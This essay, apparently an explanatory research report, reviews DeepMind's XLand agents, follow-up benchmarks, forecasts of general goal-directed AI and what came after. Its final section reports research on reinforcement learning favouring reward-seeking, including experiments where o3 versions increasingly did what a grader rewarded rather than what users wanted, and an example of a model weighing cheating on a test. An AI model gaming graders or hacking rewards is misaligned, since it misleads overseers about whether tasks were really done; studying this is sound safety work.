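Learning from recordings of other agents can avoid compute-heavy training. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used 50,000 GPU hours to produce *XLand-100B*, a dataset of about 100 billion steps from agents learning 28,876 tasks, and tried two methods on it. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to predict a learning agent's next action from its history, in the hope that the network will learn how to improve. On 1,024 unseen tasks, a network trained on a simpler companion dataset raised its average return from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 trials. The full dataset gave similar scores with somewhat faster improvement. Both results were far below the 0.9 or so that the recorded agents had reached on their own tasks. The other method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, failed even on the simplest tasks, which the researchers attribute to the agent's limited view of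 the grid.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) reports the test closest to AdA's recipe. Its method, ULEE, combines a Transformer-XL, meta-RL and an automatic curriculum, but the agent trains without access to the benchmark's goals or rewards. A second agent searches for situations that are hard for the first agent to bring about, and these become the first agent's training goals. ULEE measures difficulty by the first agent's success after several trials, not on its first attempt.

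On unseen tasks, ULEE's average return rose up to threefold over 30 trials. All three test sets came from the suite's two easiest benchmarks, trivial and small, but on two of the sets ULEE earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks. ULEE trained for at most 5 billion steps, a twentieth of AdA's total, and had to discover each goal for itself, so we can't infer from its failures how AdA would do. The tasks are hard for other methods too. Pappalardo also trained agents directly on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks for a billion steps, with the real rewards, and on the harder test sets no method solved 80 per cent of them.

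In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) tackled the shortage of reward. Their Transformer-XL agent also learns to predict a short description of its position, goal, next subgoal and what it is carrying. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, much as it did for the 2021 agents' predicate predictor. The researchers compared this agent with an otherwise identical one that didn't predict descriptions, measuring how well each learned 60 tasks during training rather than how it adapted between trials. Both solved the tasks whose goal object was already on the grid. When the agent first had to make the object by walking and carrying, predicting the description helped, often greatly. If it then had to place that object beside another, both agents did poorly, though the predictions still helped in almost half the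 tasks. When an earlier step required lining up two objects, both failed because nothing rewarded that step.

These scores can't be ranked against each other because the studies use different grids, training budgets and task selections. Some newer papers use the suite for other purposes. *ARM-FM* (2025) tests rewards written with a foundation model's help on the first 1,000 tasks of the medium benchmark. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three custom tasks, the hardest of which involves a sequence of subgoals across several rooms.

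## What did XLand tell forecasters about general capability, and were they right?

When DeepMind announced the XLand agents in July 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called them the "GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence). GPT-1 was a small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. GPT-3, released two years and two models later, could translate, answer questions and write passable prose without separate training for each task. Kokotajlo expected agents to reach the equivalent of GPT-3 after two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computation.

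Kokotajlo used "AGI" loosely, for an AI that can think and act across a very wide range of domains, even if it does so badly. By this definition GPT-3 was already AGI, though it did not pursue goals. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo pursued goals but was narrow. Kokotajlo thought the XLand agents were both general and goal-directed, at a very low level. His forecast was therefore about a broad agent well below human level.

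### How large the 2021 agents were

DeepMind's paper gave neither the size of the network nor the total computation, so outsiders estimated both. Kokotajlo used the speed of the hardware to estimate about 2 billion operations per step, and guessed that the agents were about as large as GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, then estimated 3.5 million parameters, which is about 400 times fewer than GPT-2 has and fewer than the number of synapses in a fruit fly.

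Anson Ho estimated the training computation from the hardware:

8 TPUs × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.1 × 32 agents × 7.3 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations.

The 0.1 reflects Ho's assumption that the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed, and 7.3 million seconds is about 85 days for all five generations. The figure of 32 agents is a guess based on earlier population-based training. With eight agents, the total would be a quarter as large. It would fall by another factor of about four if DeepMind's "8 TPUs" were single chips, because Ho used the speed of a four-chip board.

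The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. Ho's figures imply almost 7 billion operations per step, or about 1,900 for each of Hobbhahn's parameters. Training a simple network takes about six per parameter. The ratio is normally higher for a network that processes images, because it reuses its weights across the picture, but 1,900 is high enough to suggest that the compute estimate is too large.

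If Ho's figure is right, training the XLand agent took a quarter of the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations that went into GPT-3, for a network about a thirtieth the size of GPT-1. XLand is therefore comparable to GPT-1 only as a proof of concept. The comparison gives no reason to expect agents to improve with computation at the rate language models did.

AdA, the agent in DeepMind's next XLand paper, did not use orders of magnitude more computation either. Its network was about 100 times larger than the 2021 agents', but it trained for five weeks on 64 chips, or 320 chip-weeks. Ho's assumptions imply about 3,100 TPU-weeks for the 2021 agents, or nearly 800 with a population of eight. AdA improved on its predecessor mainly through a different kind of training and a better memory, so its results provide little evidence of what much more computation would have done.

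### Objections to the forecast

Critics replied to Kokotajlo within days. One pointed out that the laws of physics in XLand never change, so the agents generalise only to new terrain shapes and goals. Kokotajlo answered that humans and all their ancestors also evolved under a single set of laws. The critic replied that a test of generalisation should count only what is new relative to training. People evolved an intuition for space and mechanics, but a Bronze Age blacksmith still had to learn how metals behave. XLand 2.0 later partly met this objection because AdA had to discover which objects turn into which, although movement and gravity stayed the same.

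The same critic objected that XLand's goals use only propositional logic, which cannot express "all". Kokotajlo offered a bet that networks ten times larger, trained ten times longer on goals in a richer logic, would do decently. The critic was tempted but saw no way to settle the bet unless DeepMind happened to run that experiment.

They also disagreed about the agents' habit of trying things at random. The critic thought it unimpressive because recognising success is much easier than planning for it. Another reader replied that the agent had to learn when to fall back on random moves, which objects to use and when to stop, which is hard for such networks. The runs described earlier support both points, since the agents stopped at the right moment but failed when a task required building several things in sequence.

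The objection that has held up best came from a commenter who had worked on OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simpler randomised environments. The commenter argued that realistic worlds are expensive to build and that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at finding and exploiting errors in a physics simulator. Even for self-driving cars, a narrow domain, large teams needed years to make simulators good enough for training. The commenter also thought it wasteful for an agent to learn everything about the world from scratch, and said the approach would be more promising with a pretrained language model to process the goals.

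Rohin Shah, who made the most definite prediction, expected the agents to fail in any environment that did not closely resemble XLand, perhaps even after a little further training, because they had learned strategies for one class of games. But he thought the same techniques, applied to broader and more realistic domains, could produce economically useful agents. Another reader expected the XLand agents to adapt well to other physical environments. DeepMind never released XLand, so outsiders could not find out who was right.

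### Why 10³⁷ games can still be a narrow set

XLand's large number of games is compatible with Shah's view because the games recombine the same parts. Each two-player game counted fills 18 slots from the same set of about 200 predicates. A language with 200 words has more than 10⁴¹ possible 18-word sentences, but a learner who knows the words and the grammar can read them all. Similarly, an agent that can recognise and bring about each predicate, and can handle AND and OR, has most of what it needs for the whole space of games. The landscapes make this harder, but they are also built from one set of tiles.

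A forecaster therefore can't tell from a count of tasks how far an agent's ability will generalize. *Proposal*, by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, suggested measuring this directly. Scaling laws for language models relate performance to computation and data. For agents, *Proposal* would add the complexity of the problem, and ideally its closeness to real applications. It gave the analogy of a GPT-3 trained and tested only on simple sentences in basic English, whose progress would be a poor guide to that of models of unrestricted language.

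To see why complexity might matter so much, they considered an agent that simply stores one action for every combination of state and game. The number of possible policies is then

|A|^(|S| × |G|),

where |A|, |S| and |G| are the numbers of actions, states and games. With 10 actions, 10 states and 5 games, there are 10⁵⁰ policies. Doubling the number of games gives 10¹⁰⁰, while doubling the number of actions gives only about 10⁶⁵. The three researchers regard this as a severe overestimate for real agents, because a neural network treats similar situations alike. How much that helps is an empirical question.

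Meulemans and colleagues proposed to fix a standard, such as a minimum score on almost all test tasks, and measure the computation needed to reach it as the worlds, goals, actions or number of players grow. They also described a version that needs less computation, set in flat worlds with simple moving points. They were unsure whether the results would follow any simple law, and warned that real applications may not resemble a more complex XLand. A commenter on the proposal asked how many more samples would make up for having fewer kinds of problem, and suggested training networks on the output of varying numbers of short random programs, then comparing how well the networks learn real text or code.

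AdA's results supply only part of such a law. Its scores rose with network size, memory length and the number of tasks, but every measurement used tasks from the same generator or tasks written by hand in the same world. The results therefore support a forecast about a larger AdA in XLand 2.0, but not an estimate of how much computation an agent would need to run a warehouse or write software. XLand-MiniGrid's trillion-step run suggests that more experience alone may leave an agent well short of mastering even one task family.

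### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Stooke and colleagues called their method open-ended because training has no final score at which the agent is finished. The method keeps searching for agents that do better across the range of tasks, and the tasks and the standard of comparison change as the agents improve.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that, however much the observer has seen, later outputs eventually become harder to predict, which rules out a clock. Learnable means that seeing more of the history makes a given output easier to predict, which rules out random static on a screen.

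Under this definition, the products can be successive versions of an agent. Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended for a time because it kept gaining abilities on harder tasks, but they expect the novelty to level off because the environment and the network are finite. This matters for forecasts because a training process with no built-in end can still stop producing new abilities. An observer who understood XLand's predicates and production rules would find the next billion tasks fairly predictable, even if each were technically new.

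### What happened after AdA

SIMA 2, an agent DeepMind introduced in 2025, acts in many different 3D games. It is built on Google's language model Gemini, so it starts with a great deal of knowledge about objects, tools and instructions that XLand's agents lacked. Genie 3, also from 2025, uses a neural network to generate a world from a text prompt, which a player can then explore. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in these generated worlds.

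Genie 3 weakens the objection that varied worlds are too expensive, because nobody has to program each one. But its worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes, and it has no equivalent of XLand's predicates, which determine exactly whether the player has succeeded. When SIMA 2 practised without human demonstrations, Gemini proposed the tasks and judged the attempts. This allows much richer goals, but Gemini can misjudge an attempt.

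Language models now train in many environments too. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes them as first imitating carefully selected data and then doing reinforcement learning in curated environments, and expects robotics to go the same way. Gwern Branwen's reading list, *‘RL scaling’ directory*, includes a 2025 news report on start-ups that were building replicas of Amazon and Gmail for agents to practise on. It also includes a 2025 paper in which Jiang and colleagues apply meta-RL, the approach behind AdA, to language agents and find that it induces exploration.

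Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, criticize this trend as a "brute-force paradigm" of ever more environments and ever longer tasks. They think it is necessary largely because the networks are still poor at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, so each new domain needs its own training data. This closely resembles Shah's rule of thumb about XLand, and it means someone has to keep adding new kinds of variety.

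ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of XLand's original question. Players have to work out the rules and the aim of unfamiliar interactive games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By then leading models had both language pretraining and extensive reinforcement learning, so a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that this combination did not produce quick learning in new games.

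That conclusion held for about eight months. In November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported from ARC Prize's results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The scores don't show whether better pretraining, more varied practice or something else caused the improvement, but the gap between the two setups shows that the software around a model matters a great deal. Zhang and Khattab argue that such software, which they call a harness, can break an unfamiliar problem into steps that each resemble something the model has trained on. XLand's agents had to break down problems and solve them inside one network.

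### Overtaken or absorbed?

On one reading, language pretraining overtook XLand. The knowledge that makes today's agents broadly useful came mostly from text, and DeepMind built SIMA 2 around a language model. It would have had less reason to do so if XLand's generator alone could have produced general agents. This fits the Safety Gym commenter's view that pretraining was what had been missing.

On the other reading, the field absorbed XLand's central idea. Language models train first on text and then on many tasks with checkable results, much as XLand's agents trained on generated games. This similarity doesn't show that XLand influenced how language models are trained. OpenAI's Procgen and other work had already made the case for varied training, and developers of language models had their own reasons to want tasks that a program can check.

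Both readings are partly right because they concern different stages of training. Pretraining replaced XLand's random starting weights, while reinforcement learning on varied tasks remained as a later stage. Kokotajlo was right that larger networks and more varied training would produce broad, goal-directed agents within a few years. By late 2026 these agents had gone well beyond the modest level he described, though by a different route from the one his analogy suggested. XLand was good evidence that varied practice produces some generality, but only weak evidence about which system would benefit most.

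### What varied training may select for

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied environments favours strategies that work across them, including reward-seeking.

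Meinke (2026), one of the framework's co-authors, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, but solves the problem honestly because it expects the grader to notice cheating, is seeking reward without hacking it.

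A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which links the change in a trait to how strongly it goes together with success. In simplified form,

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z measures the trait, w measures success and Cov is their covariance. If half of a model's attempts show the trait, and 60 per cent of those succeed against 40 per cent of the rest, the trait appears in 60 per cent of the successful attempts. In the toy experiment of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait absent from the reward function rose when it was correlated with good actions and fell when the correlation was negative. If no available action showed the trait, it could not change at all.

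Variety matters because a habit suited to one environment gets no reward in the others. If 100,000 training attempts are spread over 10 environments, each local habit has 10,000 chances to be rewarded. Over 1,000 environments it has only 100, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 100,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, greater variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales.

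Experiments on real language models have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and taught them that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

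A model predicts reward-seeking in XLand's agents, but no one has found it. The 2021 agents never observed their reward while acting. AdA did, but in XLand a player earns reward exactly when its stated goal is true, so pursuing the goal and pursuing the reward lead to the same behaviour. Telling them apart would require giving AdA a goal and rewarding it for something else.
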